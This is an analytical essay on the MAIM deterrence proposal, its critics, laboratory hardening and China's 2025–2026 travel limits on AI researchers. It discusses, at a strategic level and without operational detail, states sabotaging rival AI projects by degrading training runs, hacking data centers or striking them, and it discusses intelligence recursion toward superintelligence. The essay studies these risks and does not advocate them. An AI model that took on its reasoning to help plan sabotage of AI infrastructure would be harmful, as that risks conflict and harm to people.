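A foreign analyst who misread the American cryptography pause might only have written a mistaken report, but the mistake would matter far more if the analyst's government had promised to sabotage any foreign project that came close to AI dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that the great powers were already approaching such a situation. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, at the time. They called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed itself.

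Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of the most powerful AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but this sabotage has to come before the project succeeds, so MAIM works only if rivals detect the project in time and recognize it as a bid for sole control.

### What would provoke sabotage

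Hendrycks and his coauthors think a rival's superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the rival kept control of it. A rival in control might use it to design weapons that defeat nuclear deterrence, and losing control would endanger everyone. Promises of peaceful use would reassure nobody. The activity they consider most destabilizing is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months might then grow until no rival could catch up.

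A recursion is also their main example of a *red line*, a threshold that triggers a response. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors halting the development of superintelligence, quotes Hendrycks in *Refining MAIM* (2025) as saying that a recursion would involve thousands of AIs, probably take months, and be "discernible and disruptable through sabotage".

The responses form a ladder of escalation that starts with espionage to learn what a rival is doing and where. Next comes covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker might degrade a training run so that the finished model performs worse than its developers expected. A state could then launch open cyberattacks, then physically strike data centers, and finally widen the hostilities, including by threatening targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to explain this ladder to one another beforehand,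 so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They add that they are not advocating attacks. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, likewise treats their argument as a forecast of what frightened states will do.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a large project would be easy to find because it needs enormous data centers, which satellites can see. The paper opposes an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence partly because rivals would soon locate it and could then attack it. Moving the computers underground would add years and great expense, cooling them would be difficult, and spies and hackers could still get in.

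By that argument, a giant building is hard to hide, but what happens inside it is much easier to hide. A commercial data center and a state crash program may use the same chips, draw similar amounts of power and look alike from above. Other technical detection methods may make the activity inside easier to identify, but for now an observer who has found the building still needs evidence of its purpose.

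### Spying, inspections and deliberate weakness

The proposal does not treat secrecy alone as a sufficient reason for sabotage. It assumes that states will spy on one another, and it includes the professional activities of AI scientists among the things worth watching, which would presumably cover publication records and travel. It also acknowledges that spying may not be enough, because a state might mistakenly cripple a data center that only runs a consumer chatbot. It therefore calls for states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. An AI system might eventually do some of these inspections by examining a rival's code and reporting only whether it complied with an agreement.

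Hendrycks and colleagues advise laboratories to keep out terrorists, criminals and disloyal employees, but not to try to shut out a superpower. RAND's highest security level requires roughly that degree of protection, which they call "implausible", and they warn that pursuing it would "heighten MAIM escalation risks". They cite as a precedent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses so that each country stayed open to retaliation. A state that hardened its AI projects would similarly take away its rivals' means of stopping it, and even rumors of hardening might alarm them.

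Security hardening is therefore more than ambiguous evidence under MAIM. Even a rival who believed the official explanation might object to it.

### False alarms and missed programs

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states cannot observe one another well enough for deterrence to work. In one example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The mistake leads to sabotage and perhaps retaliation. In another, the analysts fail to learn of a powerful new model design, and China reaches superintelligence before anyone responds.

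Arnold traces these errors to four difficulties. One is that chips, data centers and total compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) are easy to count, but progress also comes from better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data. DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 needed far less money and equipment than its American counterparts, and it surprised senior officials in Washington. This example supports his point about counting chips better than a point about secrecy, because DeepSeek had already published important parts of its method.

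Speed is another difficulty. If a breakthrough can happen faster than an intelligence service can confirm it, a frightened government must choose between waiting for better information and attacking without it. Each side knows the other faces this choice. A government that expects an attack as soon as its rival becomes suspicious has a reason to strike first, even if neither side wanted a fight.

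Observers must also monitor many laboratories, some with several sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models. He thinks China can monitor American projects more easily than the United States can monitor Chinese ones, because American companies have weak security and an open society limits counterintelligence, though some Chinese firms reduce this advantage by releasing their models.

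Finally, a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival cannot easily tell monitoring from theft. The rival will tighten secrecy in response, and perhaps spread false reports that understate its progress. Arnold considers such deception rational for a state that fears sabotage, even though it would make the arrangement less stable if the other side found out.

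### The reply from MAIM's defenders

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered Arnold and several other critics a month later. They agreed that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. But in their view, any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, and states would consider sabotage even if no one had written about it. MAIM is meant to manage that inclination through a known ladder of responses, continuing talks about red lines, and inspections.

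They also dispute that observers would have little time. They say most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They deny that a red line must be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested the limit. If talks fail to settle what is unacceptable, an early and limited act of sabotage can show a state that it has gone too far.

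The reply is persuasive about the source of the danger, though it doesn't solve Arnold's problem. A government can leave the limit on cyberattacks vague because a collapsed power grid is hard to miss, but vagueness is riskier when the forbidden act is hard to see. Limited sabotage is also an unreliable way to send a message. The target may take it for a technical fault if it stays covert, or for the first move of a larger attack if it becomes known.

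Attribution raises the same problem. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, objects that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage disrupts a project regardless of who gets the blame. That is true for the saboteur's immediate purpose, but the victim might retaliate against the wrong country.

### Red lines that nobody can see

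MIRI accepts that states will respond if a rival is building superintelligence, but thinks Hendrycks has drawn the red line in a bad place. For deterrence to work, a state must be unable to do what the line is meant to prevent without crossing it, its rivals must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must know where it is. A laboratory that automates slightly more of its research each month may never give its rivals an obvious moment to object. A foreign government has to judge this progress from a distance, when even the developers struggle to predict what a new model will be able to do and can improve it considerably after training.

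MIRI also finds the argument about inspections circular. States are supposed to obtain transparency by threatening sabotage if a rival crosses a red line, but without transparency they cannot tell whether the rival has crossed it. They could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, such as ordinary data centers, but the rival would have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail.

Radioactive dust exposed the first Soviet bomb, but a secret AI project would leave no obvious equivalent, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The article predicts that neither side would know when the other had started recursive self-improvement or reached superintelligence. Even the owner might take time to recognize what it had built. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that there will be a single threshold.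 He expects progress through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, and thinks intelligence about it is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers, which outsiders could monitor more easily. But states would have to give up many harmless uses of advanced AI along with the dangerous ones, because the rule would apply regardless of a project's purpose.

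In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military forms look so alike that checking one means exposing the other. They suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognizable, for example with distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. This could prevent some false alarms between governments that want to avoid them, but it would do little to expose a hidden program, whose managers would have good reason to leave its systems unmarked.

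### How hardening can make an attack more likely

In a *security dilemma*, one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe, and the other state's response seems to justify the original fear. MAIM could produce one even if neither government had a hidden program.

In a hypothetical case, officials in one country read that rivals may sabotage advanced AI projects. They put guards around their main laboratories, disconnect computers from outside networks, vet the staff and discourage foreign travel. Researchers publish less, since a paper might help a saboteur. Analysts abroad see several signs of secrecy appear within a few months. They also see that sabotage is becoming harder, which gives a government that might want to do it later a reason to do it soon. Their government sends more spies and hackers to investigate. The first country catches some of them, concludes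 that it was right to worry, and adds more protection.

Foreign analysts are now likely to overrate laboratory hardening as evidence of a hidden program, because the threat of sabotage has made hardening more alarming to a rival but less informative. In this illustration, before anyone talks of sabotage, a state with a hidden program has a 90% chance of hardening its laboratories and a state without one has a 30% chance. The likelihood ratio is 3, so hardening raises a 5% suspicion to about 14%. Once sabotage becomes a common topic, the chances rise to 95% and 80%. The ratio drops to about 1.2, and the same observation raises the suspicion to only about 6%.

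Hendrycks and Khoja look for more than hardening. They think other states will have "ample confirmation" of a state's belligerent intentions if it hardens its project, ignores milder acts of sabotage, and refuses both transparency and negotiation. That combination is more suspicious than hardening alone. But a government that fears attack may refuse inspectors because their reports could help an attacker choose targets, much as Saddam Hussein feared what inspectors would learn about his palaces. Refusal would be stronger evidence if the state had turned down a form of inspection that revealed little about locations and defenses.

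Hardening can also change which attacks remain possible. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), whose discussion of deterrence is otherwise sympathetic to MAIM, warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, "a dangerously unstable situation". A rival that could once have delayed a project quietly would have to leave it alone or risk a war.

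### When hardening is stabilizing

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes the opposite case in his chapter of the same volume as Vaynman and Volpe. A state is less likely to attack if it expects the attack to fail. Guards, concealment, spare facilities and the ability to rebuild can all make success look less likely, without relying on a threat that the attacker might doubt. Mueller also warns that the defender bears most of the burden in advance, partly through slower research, and that an attacker can bypass strong defenses to reach the remaining weak points. Attacks that require very few resources may stay tempting even when they are unlikely to succeed.

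Mazarr bases his strategy on resilience. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to gather better intelligence on those projects, and to disperse and protect their own. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other with a surprise attack. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also draws on that history to urge the United States to make its AI industry more resilient.

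The two camps disagree mostly about what hardening an AI laboratory would protect. A hardened missile silo preserves a state's ability to retaliate and leaves a rival no worse off if the rival doesn't attack, but a hardened laboratory may protect the very project the rival fears. If Hendrycks is right that a recursion could bring sudden dominance, strong defenses might shelter a breakout until it was too late to stop. Mazarr expects advantages to arrive slowly and unevenly. If so, no laboratory is about to deliver sudden dominance, and protecting one removes a temptation to attack.

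Even on Mazarr's assumptions, the method of hardening matters. Spare power supplies and backup data centers make an industry harder to cripple without hiding anything. Concealment, which Mazarr also recommends, protects a site by removing evidence that might have reassured a rival. Hardening is most likely to calm both sides when some inspection continues and both harden openly and at a similar pace, so that neither fears losing its last chance to act.

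According to Mueller, staying vulnerable on purpose reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could inflict enough harm to deter misbehavior. He adds that foreign audiences can almost always find something that fits their suspicions, and that they will trust actions over words.

### Watching, warning and acting

Hendrycks and Khoja remark that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI development. Sabotage should need a far better one, and a simple comparison of expected costs explains why. Let *p* be the probability that a dangerous hidden program exists, *L* the loss if it succeeds, *r* the share of that loss that some response would prevent, and *c* the cost of the response. The response is better than doing nothing if

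$$p \times r \times L > c$$

so the lowest probability that justifies it is *c*/(*rL*). The figures below are illustrative, in arbitrary units, with *L* set at 1,000. To keep the example simple, each response costs the same whether or not there is a program. The 7% and 51% are the probabilities that travel limits and a publication blackout produced in the earlier invented example.

| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if there is a program | Lowest probability that justifies it | Net benefit at 7% | Net benefit at 51% |
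|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more intelligence | 2 | 100 | 2% | +5 | +49 |
| Warn the rival and demand an explanation | 20 | 200 | 10% | −6 | +82 |
| Sabotage the project | 400 | 500 | 80% | −365 | −145 |

Travel limits alone would justify collecting more intelligence, and a blackout would also justify a warning. Neither would justify sabotage, even though a secret program is slightly more likely than not after a blackout. Sabotage could do serious harm, including provoking retaliation and war over a program that doesn't exist.

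Even 51% overstates the case for sabotage, because it is only the probability that some hidden program exists. An attack would be justified only if the program also aimed at superintelligence and was close enough to matter. If those conditions had chances of 30% and 20%, the probability of an imminent danger would be about 3%. That probability would still support collecting more intelligence, but not issuing a warning.

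If leaders thought the loss would be 10,000 units instead of 1,000, sabotage would become worthwhile once they put the probability of a secret program at 8%. A blackout that they took as proof of an imminent breakout would push their estimate well above that, even though their evidence would be no better than before. Believing that defeat would be total is therefore especially dangerous when evidence is poor. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined state. If sabotage prevented only a tenth of the original 1,000-unit loss, it would save 100 units but incur 400, and a government should reject it even if it were certain that the program existed.

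A government that expects to escape blame for covert sabotage might estimate the resulting harm at 10 units rather than 400. If sabotaging a real secret project would prevent 100 units of harm, a 10% chance that the project exists would be enough to justify the operation. Weak evidence is therefore most likely to lead to action on the lower steps of the escalation ladder, where leaders may underestimate the risk of discovery. Sabotaging a harmless laboratory would also give it a good reason to become more secretive.

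A hacker who enters a data center's network to learn what it is training may also gain the access needed to damage it later. An owner who discovers the intrusion cannot easily tell whether a foreign government was checking for a hidden program or preparing to attack one.

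## 2025–2026: China's travel limits on AI researchers

In 2024 the founder of a major Chinese AI startup canceled a trip to the United States on instructions from Beijing. By September 2026, some AI executives' spouses and children needed official permission for even a short trip abroad. News reports often call all these measures travel bans, but the measures differ widely in how much choice they leave people. Advice leaves the decision to the traveler, who may still have to report the trip. A company rule leaves it to the employer, who sometimes keeps employees' passports, and an approval requirement leaves it to the state. An exit ban is an order not to leave the country, which border officers enforce.

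Most of what outsiders know about these limits comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The government has published rules on exit bans and on sending technical staff abroad, but no list of AI researchers who need approval.

| Date | Measure | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| By February 28, 2025 | AI leaders told to avoid the United States and its allies | Advice, with a duty to report trips | Anonymous sources |
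| By mid-March 2025 | DeepSeek limits some employees' travel, and its parent company holds passports | Company rule | Anonymous sources |
| March 2026 | Two founders of Manus told they cannot leave China | Exit ban | Anonymous sources |
| By May 26, 2026 | Some AI specialists at private firms must get permission to travel | Approval requirement | Anonymous sources |
| July 1, 2026 | Investment rules restrict sending technical staff abroad | Limit on companies | Published rules |
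| September 15, 2026 | New regulations on leaving and entering China take effect | Exit bans, mostly after violations | Published rules |
| By September 28, 2026 | Some specialists' spouses and children must get permission to travel | Approval requirement | Anonymous sources |

### Advice to avoid the United States

On February 28, 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials were discouraging executives in AI, robotics and other sensitive industries from visiting the United States or its allies unless the trip was absolutely necessary. Executives who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and, on their return, tell the authorities what they had done and whom they had met, according to Reuters' summary of the Journal's report, *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025).

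Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds that officials gave these instructions in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang, the eastern province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. They had not banned travel outright. GZERO Media (2025) also described the measure as warnings.

The Journal gave two examples of the effect. One was the canceled trip of 2024, which its sources attributed to instructions from Beijing. In the other, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, declined an invitation to an AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The second example is weaker evidence, because the summaries include no report that anyone told him to decline, and a busy founder might have skipped the summit anyway.

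### Who took the DeepSeek passports, and when

The Information broke the DeepSeek story, citing three people familiar with the company. It reported that executives had "in recent weeks" forbidden some employees who developed AI models to travel abroad freely. Two other people said that the Zhejiang government had begun screening potential investors before they could meet the company's leaders. NDTV, citing the same report, said that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding key employees' passports to stop them leaving the country without approval. Nobody has reported how many people this affected. DeepSeek had about 130 employees at the time, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

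Later accounts disagree about when DeepSeek's passport rule began. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*, published in May 2026, says that the controls began at DeepSeek "earlier this year", but also places the first case in March, shortly after the release of R1 in January 2025. DigiBangla Tech's *China's Tightened Tactics on AI* (2025) repeated The Information's story on March 15, 2025. The passport rule therefore dates from early 2025, most likely February or the first half of March. The state approval requirement, a separate measure that also covers some people at DeepSeek, began in 2026.

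The reports also disagree about who was responsible. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* says the Chinese government confiscated the passports, but it cites The Information's reporting secondhand and also names High-Flyer as the company that collected them. The Decoder considered it unclear whether the company or the authorities imposed the limits. The Information's original report is the best evidence, and it attributes the order to company executives.

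Officials may still have asked for the rule. They were advising other AI leaders to stay home at the time, and the provincial government was controlling access to DeepSeek's management. The Next Web describes such arrangements as sometimes corporate policy and sometimes government guidance, with little practical difference. The distinction still matters to an outside observer, because a company that fears losing its engineers might collect their passports without state encouragement. Public evidence indicates that DeepSeek made the rule, but it is unknown whether the state prompted it.

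### What it means to hold a possible state secret

Firstpost quotes Kylie Robison, a reporter at The Verge, as writing that the passport restrictions were meant to prevent the disclosure of information that could amount to "trade secrets or even state secrets". Disclosing a state secret has very different consequences for an employee than disclosing a trade secret.

Someone who steals a company's trade secret may face a lawsuit or prison, but an employee who knows one does not need the government's permission to travel. State secrets come under the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which China revised in 2024. The law covers science and technology as well as defense and diplomacy, so a method of training AI models could count as a state secret even if it had no military use. Employers must vet the people who handle classified material, and those people need official approval to leave the country.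 After they leave the job, the state restricts their travel and choice of new employer for a further period. Passing a state secret to a foreign organization can bring life imprisonment.

The reported wording was only that the information *could* be a state secret. No public evidence shows that an authority had classified DeepSeek's work or formally designated its engineers as people with access to secrets. Managers who don't know whether the state will later classify something have good reason to treat it as secret already, because they could be in serious trouble if an employee had taken it abroad before it was classified. Anyone can download DeepSeek's released models, so the sensitive information would presumably concern unreleased models, unpublished training methods or the company's chip supply.

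Collecting passports is also legally different from an exit ban. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026), analyzing the 2026 regulations, explain that an employer's approval procedures and custody of documents are internal matters. Border officers have an order to enforce only when a competent authority has imposed a restriction and notified them. An engineer whose passport is held by High-Flyer can't board an international flight, but isn't necessarily on any government list.

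### The Manus founders

Manus, a startup that makes AI agents, began in China and moved to Singapore. In 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026), which relies on a Financial Times report with three anonymous sources, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing in March 2026. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave the country. In April, China blocked the sale.

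The order applied to two named people while officials were investigating a particular deal, and that deal is enough to explain the order. Both people had already moved abroad, so the order may have made other Chinese founders overseas more reluctant to visit home. In *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*, an article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Alexander Yen warns scientists that returning to China can mean losing the freedom to leave.

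### Approval before leaving

On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported a broader measure in a story reprinted by ThePrint as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026). Government agencies had begun to require people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important to get approval before traveling abroad. Those notified included startup founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some private-sector engineers had already been required to report their travel plans, but not necessarily to get permission.

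Bloomberg's sources said the authorities chose people by their importance to the country, not simply by rank or employer. A junior engineer with rare skills might therefore need approval when a senior manager did not. It was unclear how many people the rule covered. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond to Bloomberg's requests for comment.

The Next Web's account of the same report says companies across the industry were asking top researchers to surrender their passports. Bloomberg's story, as ThePrint reprinted it, mentions passports only at state-owned enterprises. The Next Web may have had separate information or confused the report with DeepSeek's 2025 rule, so the approval requirement is better supported than industry-wide passport collection.

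Bloomberg reported on September 28 that officials had extended the requirement to some families. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, spouses and children of certain AI and semiconductor executives now needed approval for even short trips. The measure did not ban all travel, and it was unclear whether it covered every restricted specialist's family. The Ukrainian site InternetUA adds that two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had told several specialists about the family rule, and that the authorities planned to expand the list gradually. Two sources and several families are thin evidence for a national policy, though the story is consistent with Bloomberg's May reporting.

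### What the published rules allow

The State Council, China's cabinet, promulgated regulations on leaving and entering the country on July 22, 2026, and made the text public on July 31. Mok's *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit* (2026) uses the first date, and the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) uses the second. The 19 articles took effect on September 15.

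Most of the regulation's provisions cover matters unrelated to AI, such as travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that help people obtain documents. The important part for researchers is Article 4, which lets the authorities stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country on three grounds. The table follows the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

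| Ground | Who decides | How long the ban lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The person served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years from the end of the penalty |
| The person broke the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or a provincial government after an embassy or similar body verifies the facts | Six months to three years from the person's return |
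| The person violated export-control, technology-trade or other rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | State Council departments, including the commerce department | No stated limit |

The technology ground matters most for AI researchers, and DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* notes that it has no fixed time limit. *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026), a Reuters story carried by BNN Bloomberg, describes the rules as barring citizens whom the authorities deem a potential threat to technology security. The regulation's text is narrower, because the person must also have violated a rule. Song and Guan conclude that the authorities may not use this provision to stop someone solely because of their job or employer.

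Even so, a researcher could break the relevant rules without carrying anything across a border. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether a conversation, remote access to a computer or a file in cloud storage might count as transferring controlled technology abroad. An engineer who explained an unpublished training method to a former colleague in California might be at risk if the method were subject to export controls. A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times (2026) pointed out that the words "may endanger" allow the authorities to act before any harm occurs. Article 4 does not require a court conviction on this ground.

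CISTEC, a Japanese organization that advises companies on export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly. It connects the article with the Manus case and thinks it provides a clear legal basis for exit bans whenever national security may be at risk, not only when someone has broken a specific export rule. The wording of the technology ground supports Song and Guan, but their disagreement with CISTEC matters less than it seems, because the government already had a wider power. Under China's 1985 exit law, a State Council body could refuse to let citizens leave if it believed that their departure would harm national security or cause major losses to national interests. The law that replaced it in 2013 keeps a similar power in Article 12. Shen Yu-chung, a Taiwanese official responsible for China policy, told reporters that the new regulations "legalize" border practices that previously had no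 legal foundation, but for technology they mostly make an existing power more specific.

Article 6 requires the authorities to give a banned person written notice of the facts, reasons, legal basis and ways to appeal. They may skip the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher in a sensitive field might therefore learn of a ban only at the airport, and outsiders might never learn of it. As of November 6, 2026, TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese company that follows export controls, had found no detailed rules for applying the technology ground and no reported case of its use. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that outsiders would understand how China applied its "wide remit" only after such cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Those cases may be slow to become public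 because of the exception in Article 6.

The investment rules that took effect on July 1 deal with companies. Yen quotes provisions that restrict sending technical personnel abroad, arranging training there and providing technical guidance across borders when these involve prohibited exports. A company could violate them by moving a research team to Singapore even if every member were personally free to travel.

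None of these provisions explains the approval lists that Bloomberg described. Song and Guan write that the September regulations do not create a general system of exit approval, and Article 4 does not mention relatives. The authorities have not said what they are relying on, which might be the older national security power, the rules for people with access to state secrets, or informal instructions that a prominent executive would be unwise to ignore.

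### Older controls on officials and sensitive fields

Chinese citizens are generally free to travel. They and foreign visitors made a record of more than 697 million trips into and out of the country in 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's website. But the state has long restricted travel by particular groups. Senior officials and executives of state companies with access to confidential information face limits on private travel, and state-owned enterprises commonly hold their executives' passports. Prominent university researchers and nuclear scientists have also faced restrictions. In 2023 the government tightened the limits on civil servants and employees of state-linked companies as part of a campaign against foreign influence.

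China also imposes exit bans on people who hold no secrets. Its courts have issued tens of thousands of them in a single year, nearly all in civil cases. If a Chinese businessperson can't leave the country, an unpaid debt is therefore a more plausible explanation than work at a secret laboratory.

The AI measures apply existing methods to new people. DeepSeek's parent company did with passports what state-owned enterprises routinely do with their executives' passports. The approval requirement resembles the treatment of officials, but it covers founders and engineers at privately owned companies. The measures involving relatives also have a precedent, since Song and Guan note that some officials must report a spouse's or child's move abroad. Requiring relatives to get permission for a short trip is stricter.

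Given this history, the approval rule may show only that officials have added AI to the fields they consider strategic. That would fit Bloomberg's account that the state views leading AI engineers as strategic assets.

### Four reported motives and what each predicts

The sources behind these stories give four main reasons for the limits: leaks, the detention of executives abroad, recruitment by foreign companies, and the loss of whole companies. The reasons overlap, but each would lead officials to restrict somewhat different people and trips.

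| Motive | People officials would restrict most | Trips they would worry about most | Other measures they would probably take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing leaks | Anyone who knows unpublished methods, whatever their rank | Conferences and meetings with foreign researchers | Questioning travelers on their return, limiting papers and video talks |
| Avoiding detention abroad | Famous founders and executives | The United States and countries that might arrest someone at its request | Warnings, since the traveler also wants to avoid arrest |
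| Preventing recruitment | Skilled engineers, including junior ones | Job interviews, long visits and trips with the whole family | Restricting headhunters |
| Keeping companies in China | Founders and major owners | Trips connected with a sale or relocation | Screening investors, blocking deals |

The fear of detention goes back to December 2018, when Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States. She could not return to China until September 2021. Chinese officials worried that the United States might also hold an AI executive and use the case in negotiations. That worry would explain why the 2025 advice focused on executives and on travel to the United States and its allies. It would not explain why returning travelers had to describe whom they had met, or why DeepSeek restricted the staff who built its models,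 since few governments would detain a little-known engineer for leverage.

Fear of leaks explains those details better. Officials were concerned that experts abroad might reveal confidential information about China's progress, and a research engineer has more to reveal than most executives. Preventing leaks is also the only one of the four motives that the government has come close to stating in public. In an official explanation of the September regulations, which appears in machine translation on the trading site Webull, the authorities complained of people who left the country and illegally transferred technology overseas. The consultancy Trivium, quoted in ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026), read the regulations as further evidence of how seriously China takes such transfers. But a person can leak a file just as easily from inside China. If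 leaks were the whole explanation, officials should also be limiting papers and online contacts with foreigners. Fear of leaks also doesn't explain restricting the executives' young children, who would have no secrets to reveal.

The family rule fits the recruitment motive better. A researcher whose family must stay in China has a strong reason to come back, and a family that leaves together may be emigrating. NDTV's summary of the DeepSeek story mentions a wish to keep key employees from deserting the company. Noqta (2026), a weak source for this claim, reports that officials in Zhejiang also told headhunters to stop recruiting from DeepSeek. This motive would also explain choosing people by their individual importance, since a foreign company would choose them the same way. But fear of another Meng case could explain the family rule too. A foreign government could detain or pressure an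 executive's relatives, so officials might want to know where they were.

Limits meant to prevent recruitment could also backfire. Bloomberg pointed out that ambitious engineers may now leave earlier in their careers, before they are important enough to be put on the list. Private companies might find it harder to hire people who want to travel or work with colleagues abroad.

The wish to keep companies in China explains the Manus order better than any other motive, because the founders were selling the company and officials were investigating the sale. It also fits the screening of DeepSeek's investors. According to The Next Web, the planning agency and other bodies told the AI companies Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance in late April 2026 to refuse American money in new funding rounds unless they had prior clearance. But the advice and the DeepSeek passport rule of early 2025 came before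 the Manus sale, so the sale can't have caused them. Bloomberg's sources said in May that the approval requirement was not necessarily connected with Manus. In September, Bloomberg reported that the sale had increased officials' worries about losing technology and talent, so it may have sped up an existing policy.

The approval requirement could serve all four motives, so it is weak evidence for any one of them. Decisions on individual applications would reveal more. If officials readily approved trips to Singapore but refused trips to the United States, they would probably be worried about detention. If they allowed family vacations but refused research visits, leaks would be the more likely concern. Refusals that mostly affected families traveling together would suggest a fear of emigration. No record of these decisions is public, and applicants who hope to travel later have little reason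 to tell reporters about a refusal.

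## 2025–2026: evidence for and against a hidden Chinese program

Travel limits alone can't show whether China has a hidden AI program, because at least three explanations fit them. An observer can learn more by asking what else each explanation predicts.

Under the *crash program* explanation, the state has secretly ordered an urgent, heavily funded push for very advanced AI. Under *industry protection*, it wants to keep valuable companies, people and methods in China and has no large secret AI project. Under *parallel work*, it protects the industry in the same way, but the armed forces, ministries or spy services also run secret AI projects of a more ordinary size.

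| Evidence | Crash program | Industry protection | Parallel work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | Leading authors at several institutions stop publishing on the same topics | Companies withhold methods they can sell but publish other work | Most authors keep publishing, and a few in military fields stop |
| Model releases | Companies stop releasing their best models or fall behind | Releases continue, with limits on what rivals could copy | Releases continue, perhaps without the most dangerous abilities |
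| Careers | Famous researchers leave their jobs and take no public new post | Researchers stay in known jobs or move between companies | A few researchers take unexplained government posts |
| Procurement | Huge purchases of chips and power with no plausible customer | Purchases roughly match what the companies sell | Military and security bodies buy servers, models and services |
| Travel | Limits on everyone in the project, whatever a rival would pay them | Limits on people whom rivals would want to hire | Both kinds of limit, on different people |

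The crash program column assumes that the program absorbs the leading companies. A program that left them alone and recruited elsewhere would look to outsiders much like parallel work, but with larger purchases and more people missing from public view.

### Models that anyone can download

On October 23, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the model Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that they were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also explained roughly how the company had made the model. Moonshot gave Kimi K3, an earlier model with nearly three trillion parameters, much more training by trial and reward, in hundreds of kinds of work at once.

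Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to the best model available anywhere at the time. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No earlier open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, had scored so well against the leaders.

Moonshot's release of a model that keeps up with American models is hard to reconcile with a crash program that has absorbed the leading companies. Such a program would have first claim on Moonshot's engineers and computers, and the company would struggle to compete using what remained. A state might still let a company release a model to keep up appearances, but one a year behind the leaders would have looked normal and revealed much less.

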